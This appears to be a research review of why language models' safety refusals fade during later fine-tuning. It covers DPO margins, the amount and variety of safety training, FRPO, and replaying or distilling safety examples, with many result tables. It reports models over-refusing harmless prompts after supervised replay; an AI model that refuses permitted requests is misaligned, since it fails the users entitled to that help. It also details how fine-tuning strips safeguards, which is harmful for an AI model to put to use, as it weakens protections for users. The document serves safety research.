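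The stages differ in their data as well as their objectives, so DPO's fading weight on satisfied pairs may not be what reduces safety. A DPO dataset that mostly rewards helpfulness could cause the same drop in safety under any loss. Testing whether the fading weight is responsible would require repeating the DPO stage on the same pairs with a loss that keeps its weight on satisfied ones.

The fine-tuning experiments also lack a comparison model whose objective kept pushing at full strength after refusal became reliable. Their models learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning or some combination, and safety eroded after each. The erosion after supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule out saturating objectives as the cause, because supervised fine-tuning also pushes less as the model learns, even though it has no margin threshold or silent groups. If a model chooses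 the right opening token for a refusal with probability p, supervised training pushes up the log-odds of that token in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance ranged from 0% after fine-tuning on ORCA to 18% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, although its original safety training was the same in each case. A comparison between two models with different original objectives could therefore mislead if researchers fine-tuned them on different data, because the data alone could produce a gap that large.

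## Whether stronger original training makes refusals last longer

The thin-reserve explanation predicts that later fine-tuning will remove refusals sooner if their margin is small. Nobody appears to have published the cleanest test, which would compare copies of one model trained with a saturating and a non-saturating objective. Researchers have instead varied the amount of safety training, the variety of examples and when they appear in training. Each of these comparisons tests part of the explanation.

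### Strong and weak preferences

Bhandari and colleagues measured margins directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference, such as harmlessness, and then on another, such as helpfulness. They used four public datasets and both training orders, with LoRA and a single random seed. After each stage they scored held-out pairs, always with the original model as the reference.

In HH-RLHF, a set of human-rated conversations, harmlessness training produced a margin of 0.925, which fell to 0.707 after helpfulness training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness examples paired a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, the margin was 14.07 and rose to 16.93 after helpfulness training. At first sight, this fits the thin-reserve explanation, since only the weaker preference eroded.

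But the strong preference grew, which a reserve can't explain. The runs in the opposite order suggest why. Training the original model on PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs alone raised its harmlessness margin by 1.32, while HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs lowered it by 0.36. So the later data taught some harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF but worked against it in HH-RLHF. The table extends this comparison to all eight runs. Its last column shows the effect of the same later data on a model that had not first trained on the preference.

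| Preference | Margin after its own training | Margin after later training | Change | Change without earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | 3.78 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.93 | 0.72 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.07 | 16.93 | +2.86 | +1.32 |
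| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.62 | 1.23 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 8.20 | 15.11 | +6.92 | +6.15 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 13.11 | +7.78 | +7.47 |

The last two columns have the same sign in every row and are roughly similar in size in most. Whether a preference weakened depended much more on the later data than on its initial margin.

This weakens the contrast between 0.925 and 14.07, but it supports the thin-reserve explanation's weakest assumption, that large and small margins shrink by the same amount under the same training. HH-RLHF's helpfulness margin fell by about 0.5 whether it started at 0.73 or at zero. Verbosity started with a margin more than four times that of coherence and lost only slightly more, so it kept 93% of its margin while coherence kept 78%. If losses are roughly fixed, a larger starting margin leaves more after training.

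An average margin can be misleading, though. The helpfulness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF doubled during harmlessness training, but the share of pairs on which the model did better than the original fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, so large gains on a minority of pairs must have raised the average. Bhandari and colleagues also scored fixed answers from the datasets, not answers the model wrote. The model may therefore refuse the same requests even after its harmlessness margin falls by 0.22.

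### Which pairs lost the most

Comparing pairs within one dataset partly avoids this difficulty, because all of them go through the same later training. Bhandari and colleagues sorted each set of pairs by margin after the initial stage and split them into quarters. They measured the margin as the difference in average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The table shows how that margin changed, with positive numbers for gains.

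| Preference | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

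Losses are not equal at this level. The highest-margin pairs lost the most helpfulness in HH-RLHF, but gained the most in PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. A pair with a large margin may be easier to move in either direction, as it would be if the margin were a product of weights that have all grown. That doesn't explain the results for HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, which are the closest of these to refusals under pressure. Among those pairs, the lower-margin half lost the most and the higher-margin half hardly changed.

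Regression to the mean could produce some of the losses. A pair's margin after the initial stage depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples in that run, and the highest quarter tends to contain pairs whose margins were raised by chance. More training of any kind changes these chance effects, so margins tend to fall in the highest quarter and rise in the lowest, as they did for coherence. Regression to the mean can't explain the results for PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback, where the quarters moved further apart. Sorting the pairs by their margins in a separate run with another seed would remove most of this effect.

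The quarters are also an imperfect measure of how strongly DPO had trained each pair, because this margin is calculated without a reference model. The highest quarter therefore includes pairs that the original model ranked well even before this training.

Bhandari and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients. At intervals during the later stage, they compared the new objective's gradient with the earlier objective's on a fixed batch. The average angle between the two gradients ranged from 88.4 to 90.4 degrees across all eight runs, nearly a right angle, so they concluded that the objectives were not directly opposed. They suggest that indirect drift or the loss of exposure to the earlier data is a likelier cause.

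A right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. The LoRA adapters have about 84 million trainable weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in size. The measured cosines ran from −0.007 to 0.028, so some were much larger than random directions would typically give. Noise from small batches also pulls a measured cosine towards zero. In UltraFeedback, the cosines were within 0.004 of zero while the earlier margins rose by about 7, so the angle is a poor guide to how far a margin will move.

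### More safety examples

Hsiung and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of the amount of safety training. They varied the number of safety examples, in addition to selecting examples by their similarity to the later data, and then applied the same harmless fine-tuning. The table gives harmful compliance rates for Llama-2 models. The rows for 1,000 and 5,000 examples use random selections from the full set of 7,774.

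| Safety examples | 7B, before | 7B, after Alpaca | 7B, after SAMSum | 13B, before | 13B, after Alpaca | 13B, after SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 71.0% | 49.7% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 28.7% | 59.3% | 80.0% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 11.3% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 9.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% |

The last two rows matter most because those models looked almost equally safe before the later fine-tuning. The gap between the 7B models grew from 3.3 points to 9.0 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 7.0 after SAMSum. The gap between the 13B models grew from 2.3 points to 15.3 and 23.0, respectively. Models that scored similarly on the original test therefore differed more in how well their safety lasted, as the thin-reserve explanation predicts.

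The fall in log-odds roughly measures how much of its reserve each model lost. After training on Alpaca, the log-odds of a safe answer fell by 1.5 in the 7B model with 1,000 safety examples, by 2.3 with 5,000 and by 2.6 with all 7,774. The models with more safety examples lost more but still gave safe answers more often. In the 13B models, the fall was larger with 5,000 examples (2.2) than with the full set (1.8).

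Chance could account for part of these gaps. When Cao and colleagues repeated a harmless fine-tune with three random seeds, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points and in one case by 26. All four gaps widened, but they come from only two pairs of starting models. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 13B models with 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples were no safer than the one with none, and only the full set helped. Even if the benefit is real, it may come from wider coverage rather than more training, because larger sets of safety examples also include more kinds of harmful request.

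Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the same kind of safe answers for different lengths of time, up to 1,024 steps, and then on unsafe answers. However long the safety training had lasted, the models quickly fell back to their original safety rate. This would make sense if margins grow logarithmically, because going from 128 steps to 1,024 would then add only about ln 8, or 2.1, to the margin, and training on unsafe answers can remove that much very quickly.

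Extra safety training also gave Hsiung and colleagues' models only modest protection against unsafe data. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 7B model reached 76% harmful compliance if its earlier safety training had used 1,000 examples, and 64% if it had used the full set. Like the rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues, these tests are a poor guide to the effects of training on arithmetic.

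Longer safety training changed the weights of Huang and colleagues' models in a lasting way, but it did not preserve the safe behaviour. Once Gemma-2-2B's safety rate had fallen back to the starting level, they measured the probability it still assigned to the safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the model with no safety training, −1.15 after 128 steps of it and −1.04 after 1,024. The order was the same with all three seeds. When safety training resumed, the models that had previously had more of it relearned faster.

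### Equal refusal rates, unequal lifetimes

The refusal rate at the end of safety training does not by itself determine how long refusals last. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares ordinary models with models whose pretraining included safety measures. After safety instruction tuning, all of them had low harmful compliance rates. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's school arithmetic then nearly quadrupled the rate in the ordinary models but raised it only marginally in the models with safety pretraining.

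A smaller effect appears in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), which compares two branches of a model that differed only near the end of pretraining, when one received safety data. Both branches later went through DPO, starting from matched checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO data were votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Refusal fell by 9.1 points in the branch without the safety data and by 6.8 in the other, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds. With a lower learning rate for DPO, the two branches ended with similar refusal rates.

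Both results are evidence against judging durability by the final refusal rate, but they are less helpful in explaining why some refusals last longer. Putting safety data in pretraining makes safety training earlier but also adds more of it, so the models may have had larger margins that the tests could not detect. They may also have learned refusals in a form that arithmetic disturbs less. Neither comparison varies the objective that taught the model to refuse.

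Huang and colleagues varied the wording of refusals by pairing the same harmful requests with four sets of answers: one fixed sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), ten stock sentences, ordinary safe answers from Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles, from witty to poetic. Models trained on less varied answers reached lower safety rates. Their safety also declined faster during later training, whether on Alpaca or on unsafe answers, even when compared with models that started at the same safety level.

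Their theory offers a reason. In its simplest form, where an answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't spill over to others, each step of later training changes the log-odds of a safe answer in proportion to

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ² + D

Here p is the probability of a safe answer, aᵢ is the share of safe answers that take form i, bⱼ is the share of unsafe answers that take form j, and D is the push from the new data. When p is near 1, the leading term dominates the model's own contribution. This term is −1 if every refusal uses the same sentence and −0.1 if refusals are split equally among ten sentences, so the pull on the varied refusals is a tenth as strong.

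In the same formula, the leading term is −0.99 times the sum at a refusal rate of 99% and −0.9999 times the sum at 99.99%. In this simplified theory, then, more and less reliable refusals lose log-odds at practically the same rate, so a larger margin takes longer to lose. But continued training could also make a model settle on one stock refusal, which would speed up the loss even as the margin grew. Whether a developer gains by training on satisfied refusals would depend on which effect is larger.

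The experiment supports the theory only loosely. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces in their formula, which would be impractical in a model of this size. They tested the models on the same harmful requests used in safety training. All the models had trained on Alpaca before learning to refuse, so the later Alpaca stage repeated familiar data and may have undone the refusals more easily than new data would have.

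### Training against the worst nearby model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the objective itself. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), modifies GRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward of the model as it stands. FRPO maximises the reward of the worst model that later fine-tuning might turn it into:

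maximise over π: min over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ on average

Here π is the model in training, Q is any model within a distance ρ of it, r is the reward and π_ref is the model before safety training. The training program doesn't have to search for Q. The worst Q within reach multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(−r/λ), which favours the low-reward answers. Substituting it back, and treating λ as a setting to choose, turns the reward term into

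−λ log E_π[e^(−r/λ)]

A large λ gives back the ordinary average reward. A small λ makes rare failures expensive. Suppose a refusal earns 1, a robbery plan earns 0, and λ is 0.2, the value Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety:

| Refusal rate | Average reward | FRPO's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.875 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.997 |

Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 0.01 to the average reward but 0.18 to FRPO's objective. The objective therefore rewards improvements that an ordinary safety test can barely detect.

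Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with both GRPO and FRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and kept every model at a similar distance from its starting point. The safety rewards ended nearly equal, with GRPO very slightly ahead. The FRPO models did a little better on the harmless prompts, so they had not simply become more cautious. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or GSM8K. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals on HarmBench and gave less harmful answers on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests. The advantage was larger for Mistral, which has few safeguards of its own.

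In the Alpaca run, the GRPO model had the highest safety reward while it was still close to its starting point, but its reward fell below that of the FRPO models as fine-tuning moved it further away. Anyone comparing safety rewards at the end of safety training, or even shortly after fine-tuning began, would have chosen the GRPO model, which was less durable.

Sabbaghi and colleagues plot the safety results as curves and give exact figures for a parallel experiment in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and then fine-tuned it on code:

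| Training method | Mathematics, before code training | Mathematics, after | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

Two models that both started at 73.0% ended 22 points apart after fine-tuning. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three seeds and vary by 2 or 3 points. Both models learned to code equally well, so the more durable one did not keep its score simply by learning less. On Mistral, too, fine-tuning on GSM8K produced similar arithmetic scores for both methods (55.5% for GRPO and 56.2% for FRPO).

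It is less clear that a larger margin made the difference. FRPO is designed to keep the reward flat as the model changes, and that flatness can come from a larger margin or from weights whose small changes matter less. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises for flatness in the weights directly, also helped when Sabbaghi and colleagues added it to GRPO, though less than FRPO did. When they removed FRPO's statistical correction for small groups of answers, the training curves looked the same, but the model lost more safety in later fine-tuning.

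One of their results does favour stronger training. When they loosened the KL penalty and let safety training move the model further from its starting point, safety held up better afterwards, as long as the model stayed helpful. But durability can have a drawback when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. When they used reinforcement learning to make Mistral more helpful, the versions that kept more safety became slightly less helpful.

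FRPO does not replace the missing test, because its update, like GRPO's, is zero when all eight answers to a harmful request earn the same reward. With yes-or-no rewards, the two methods update the model in the same direction and differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Sabbaghi and colleagues' version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, gives a group with one harmful answer in eight less than half the weight of an evenly split group. FRPO at λ = 0.2 gives it at least 1.7 times the weight of an evenly split group. FRPO therefore puts more weight on requests that the model almost always refuses, but only while some of the sampled answers are still harmful.

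## Rehearsing safety examples during later training

If refusals fade because nothing in later training corrects them, putting safety examples back into that training should stop the decline. It usually does, but the result depends on which responses the model is trained to give. Training on supplied refusals makes a model refuse much more often, even when a request only sounds dangerous. Training the model to match its earlier outputs prevents most of the decline but also preserves its earlier faults.

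### The original recipe

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, then trained LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer and hardly changed their scores on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

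The LLaMA models had no earlier safety training, so this experiment showed that a few hundred examples can teach refusal. Later researchers studied whether such examples can also preserve refusal in models that already had it.

### Two signals from one example

A replayed safety example can provide either of two training signals. Supervised replay is supervised fine-tuning on the supplied refusal. Logit distillation uses stored logits, which are the raw scores that an earlier version of the model gave to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. It penalises the current model for departing from those logits on the same example. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as Dark Experience Replay (DER), using logits saved at various points in training.

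Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, put both signals into one loss:

L = CE(task examples) + β CE(replayed examples) + α MSE(current logits, stored logits)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of the target answers, where p is the probability the model gives each token. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. Supervised replay sets β to 1 and α to 0, distillation does the reverse, and the combined method sets both to 1.

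Supervised replay and distillation act very differently on satisfied examples. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model declines or helps, and the model declined 90% of the time before later fine-tuning. Supervised replay increases the log-odds of declining in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current chance of declining. Distillation changes them in proportion to the old log-odds minus the current log-odds.

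| Current chance of declining | Push from supervised replay | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.30 | +1.35 |
| 90% (the old level) | +0.10 | 0 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −2.40 |

The columns use different scales, so only the directions are comparable. Supervised replay keeps pushing refusal above its old level, though with decreasing strength. Distillation has no gradient at the old level. It pulls the model back towards that level if refusal becomes less likely, but also if refusal becomes more likely.

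### A comparison with matched controls

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders. Without replay, mean harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

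The replay runs added the same 500 examples to the training data for every task, where they made up about 9% of the total. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The examples included only requests that the original model already handled correctly, so the experiment tests renewed training on satisfied examples. But this filter checked the model's responses and not its margins, so the model may have only narrowly favoured the correct response to some requests.

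The table gives averages over three of the task orders. In the control runs, the replay examples had the same places in the batches but contributed nothing to the loss. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
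| Mistral, control | 71.2% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, control | 41.7% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

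Refusals faded in the control runs and persisted in the replay runs, as erosion by omission predicts. Distillation supports this explanation most directly, because it mainly returns the model to its old level, yet it prevented all of the rise in harmful compliance on both models.

Distillation also preserved the models' existing faults. Mistral had complied with half of the harmful requests before distillation, and it complied with nearly as many afterwards. Llama had refused 72.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, all of them harmless, and it kept this tendency after distillation. In the control runs, its refusal rate on these prompts dropped to 8.3%, so ordinary fine-tuning had made it more willing to answer in general, which was an improvement on harmless prompts.

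The contrast between the two signals held across three random seeds for one task order. It also appeared in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, where harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 15.4% without replay. Distillation kept harmful compliance at 2.1%, while supervised replay lowered it to 1.2% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6%.

### Why supplied refusals do more than preserve

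Supervised replay cut Mistral's harmful compliance from 52.1% to 1.0%, even though Mistral already refused every harmful request in the replay buffer. Training again on satisfied examples therefore changed how the model answered requests it had been getting wrong.

The wording of the target refusals may explain part of this, because it came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, rather than from Mistral. Mistral could have reliably refused a request in its own words while giving the supplied refusal a low probability. The example would then still have a large gradient, even though the model's behaviour already satisfied it. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from strengthening existing refusals and how much from teaching new ones.

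Measurements inside the models suggest that supervised replay taught Llama a new way to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the direction from a model's average internal state on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones, then removed that direction from the model's computation. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay, so the new refusals hardly depended on the direction that had supported the old ones. The researchers examined only one layer, and the new refusals may depend on another direction or layer instead. The difference was smaller in Mistral, where removing the direction eliminated 32% of refusals after distillation and 19% after supervised replay.

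In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model write its own safety data, which offers a way to separate the effect of the wording from that of the rehearsal. For each of 38 subjects, such as theft or weapons, they told the model that it had refused a request on that subject and asked it to repeat the request. They filtered the results and had the model answer each remaining request. A second model, WildGuard, then flagged unsafe answers, and the original model wrote refusals to replace them.

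Training a model on its own unfiltered answers should, on average, exert no push at the start:

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers y, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Like distillation, such training should start to push the model only after the model has changed. Removing the unsafe answers also pushes the model towards safety, but only weakly on requests that it already handles well.

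The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fit this reasoning. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned it on five tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the mixture. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with an average of 3.7% of harmful requests across four test sets.

| Safety data | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| The model's own answers, including unsafe ones | 6.0% |
| The model's own answers, without unsafe ones | 5.0% |
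| The model's own answers, with refusals in place of unsafe ones | 0.6% |

Results varied by almost a point between repeated runs, so the first two rows are indistinguishable and the third is only slightly better. Nearly all the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had been answering. Rehearsing the model's own correct answers preserved much less than distillation did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. This may be because distillation corrects the scores of every possible token, whereas an ordinary training answer provides only one target token at each position. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used very different learning rates and test sets.

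### What omission leaves unexplained

Alssum and colleagues tested several methods of protecting refusals, some of which reuse safety examples. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests, and then fine-tuned it on arithmetic, film-review sentiment or code. Their version of DER used 250 stored refusals for arithmetic and sentiment, and 500 for code. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but it uses them to remove the part of an update that would raise the loss on them, rather than training on them directly. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It penalises changes in the model's last internal state as it processes the customer's own data.

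| Method | Harmful compliance after arithmetic | After film reviews | After code | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

DER kept harmful compliance far lower here than distillation did on Mistral, because its stored logits came from a model that had just undergone safety training.

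A-GEM never pushes the model towards refusing more, so its success suggests that conflicting updates caused most of the loss of safety behaviour. It also recalculates the safety gradient as training proceeds, so it can detect conflicts that arise from curvature.

LwF is harder to reconcile with the omission claim. The later training contained no safety examples, yet the model kept refusing harmful requests, so limiting how much it changes can prevent the damage that safety examples would otherwise have to correct. The LwF experiment needs repeating, however, because Alssum and colleagues report the same three harmful compliance rates for runs in which a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, and separate runs would rarely agree so exactly.

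The order of tasks also mattered in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without replay. Training Llama on science questions first raised its harmful compliance to 10.4%, while orders that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. In one Mistral run, harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final task, which was code. None of these tasks included safety examples, so the differences must come from the new data and from what the model had learned before.

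The same amount of rehearsal also protects against some kinds of data better than others. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed one safety example from the Aegis dataset into every hundred task examples. This cut Mistral's harmful compliance from 90% to 28% after training on arithmetic, but only from 82% to 81% after training on code. One safety example per hundred may have been too few to offset the code data's stronger push towards harmful compliance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used about nine times as large a share of replay, and with both signals on, Mistral ended below its original level in every order, including those that finished with code.

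### Which examples to rehearse

Adding data labelled "safe" can be worse than adding nothing. When Zhang and colleagues added random examples from BeaverTails at the same one-in-a-hundred rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmful compliance over seven tasks rose from 20.2% to 59.2%. Fang and colleagues also found that BeaverTails made Llama less safe, even after they removed every answer labelled unsafe.

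In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Some examples gave a harmless answer to a harmful request without refusing. Pham and colleagues suggest that these may teach the model to go along with harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests gave the strongest protection. When they replaced the answers to harmful BeaverTails requests with refusals, the trained model was safer at every sample size than one trained on a random selection of the dataset's "safe" pairs.

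Rehearsal could use harmful requests that the model already refuses or ones that it answers unsafely. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis by whether the model refused them, and used the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every request. In all three models they tested, training on requests the model had answered unsafely led to less harmful compliance than training on requests it had refused.

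This is good evidence about how to make a model safer with few safety examples, but weaker evidence about how to preserve the refusals it already makes. Training on requests the model gets wrong can teach it new refusals, which lowers the overall rate of harmful responses even if some old refusals fade. To measure preservation, researchers would need to retest only the requests the model refused before fine-tuning.

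The DataRx method refines this choice by scoring each candidate. It measures how much more the supplied answer resembles a refusal, in the model's internal states, than the model's own answer does, and selects the examples with the largest gaps. On BeaverTails, this brought Llama's average harmful compliance down to 13.7%. Part of that gain came from using only refusals. An alternative that also used only refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm, reached 27.9%, still worse than adding no safety data. Careful selection mattered much less with the cleaner Aegis data, where harmful compliance was 7.5% with random examples and 4.3% with DataRx.

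### How much is enough

Pham and colleagues added different numbers of safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions to measure the effect of quantity. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance on SALAD-Bench prompts that include attempts to bypass refusals. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Random selection | Refusals only, balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
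| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Adding 250 examples, or 1.25% of the instructions, gave most of the benefit, and careful selection helped most when there were few examples. The paper's headline result, a 41% reduction in average harm scores, came from 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the instructions, although the abstract says 0.05%. These experiments used the base Llama-2-7B model rather than its safety-trained chat version, so they mainly show how much data it takes to teach refusals alongside other instructions.

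A model that has already had safety training may need less rehearsal. When Alssum and colleagues trained on arithmetic data with a tenth of the examples harmful, DER kept harmful compliance at 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250. Small amounts of review also helped with reasoning prompts that models had already mastered.

Rehearsing more safety data does not reliably make a model safer. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of self-generated safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak after arithmetic training rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries, but didn't test that explanation. Zhang and colleagues also saw harmful compliance rise in some cases as they added more Aegis data, and suspect that the model overfit to a narrow range of risks.

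### The cost in harmless requests

Over-refusal is the clearest drawback of continuing to reinforce refusals. After supervised replay, Mistral refused five times as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as it had originally. A customer might not notice, because performance on the new tasks hardly changed. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under ordinary fine-tuning and all three kinds of replay.

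It is harder to tell from Alssum and colleagues' results whether distillation increases over-refusal. After arithmetic training with some harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Alssum and colleagues give no rate for the safety-trained model before this stage, so distillation may have preserved existing over-refusal without adding to it, as it largely did on Llama in the factorial experiment. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so their model, which had a harmful compliance rate of 0.6%, may also refuse many harmless prompts.

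The wording of refusals in the training data affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares answers that only state a refusal with answers that only explain what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B models trained on 256 stated refusals complied with 48% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and those trained on 1,024 complied with 24%. With explanations, the rate was 71% for both numbers of examples, while compliance with harmful requests stayed between 1% and 6%. This may be because a model can easily learn to give the same short refusal whenever it sees an alarming word, whereas an explanation has to fit the particular request.

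Adding harmless examples also helps, especially if they resemble the harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced their 70:30 mixture with an even split of harmful and harmless examples, using both replay signals on Mistral. In the two task orders they tested, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 6 points and 1 point. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also reports the best balance with equal numbers, 1,200 of each.

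Ordinary harmless examples may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training that included about 22,000 Alpaca examples still led to severe over-refusal. A set of 248 harmless examples, written to contain the same cues as the harmful requests, gave a much better trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Replaying more general conversation is therefore unlikely to correct a model that has learned to refuse any request containing the word "kill".

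### Who can add the examples

Alssum and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload. The company knows what the original safety data contained, and because it controls the training program, it can add safety examples without the customer's help. Even when 30% of the uploaded examples were harmful, DER held harmful compliance to 4.8%, compared with 84.8% under ordinary fine-tuning. LwF failed at these higher proportions, with harmful compliance reaching 55.6% when only 20% of the data was harmful.

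A customer who downloads a model and trains it independently rehearses safety examples only by choice, and usually without access to the original safety data. Data generated by the model itself can be used instead. Fang and colleagues' method took about 13 minutes on one H100, a data-centre processor, and the data can be reused for several later tasks. On OLMo 2, the only model they tested whose original safety data are public, the generated data worked as well as the originals (0.5% and 0.6% harmful compliance). This was an easy test, because harmful compliance reached only 0.95% without any safety data.

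Distillation requires the original model's logits, which a customer with the weights can compute before fine-tuning. Storing the full logits for 500 answers of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per logit. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, replay increased the number of updates per task by only about 10%, from 936 to 1,032.

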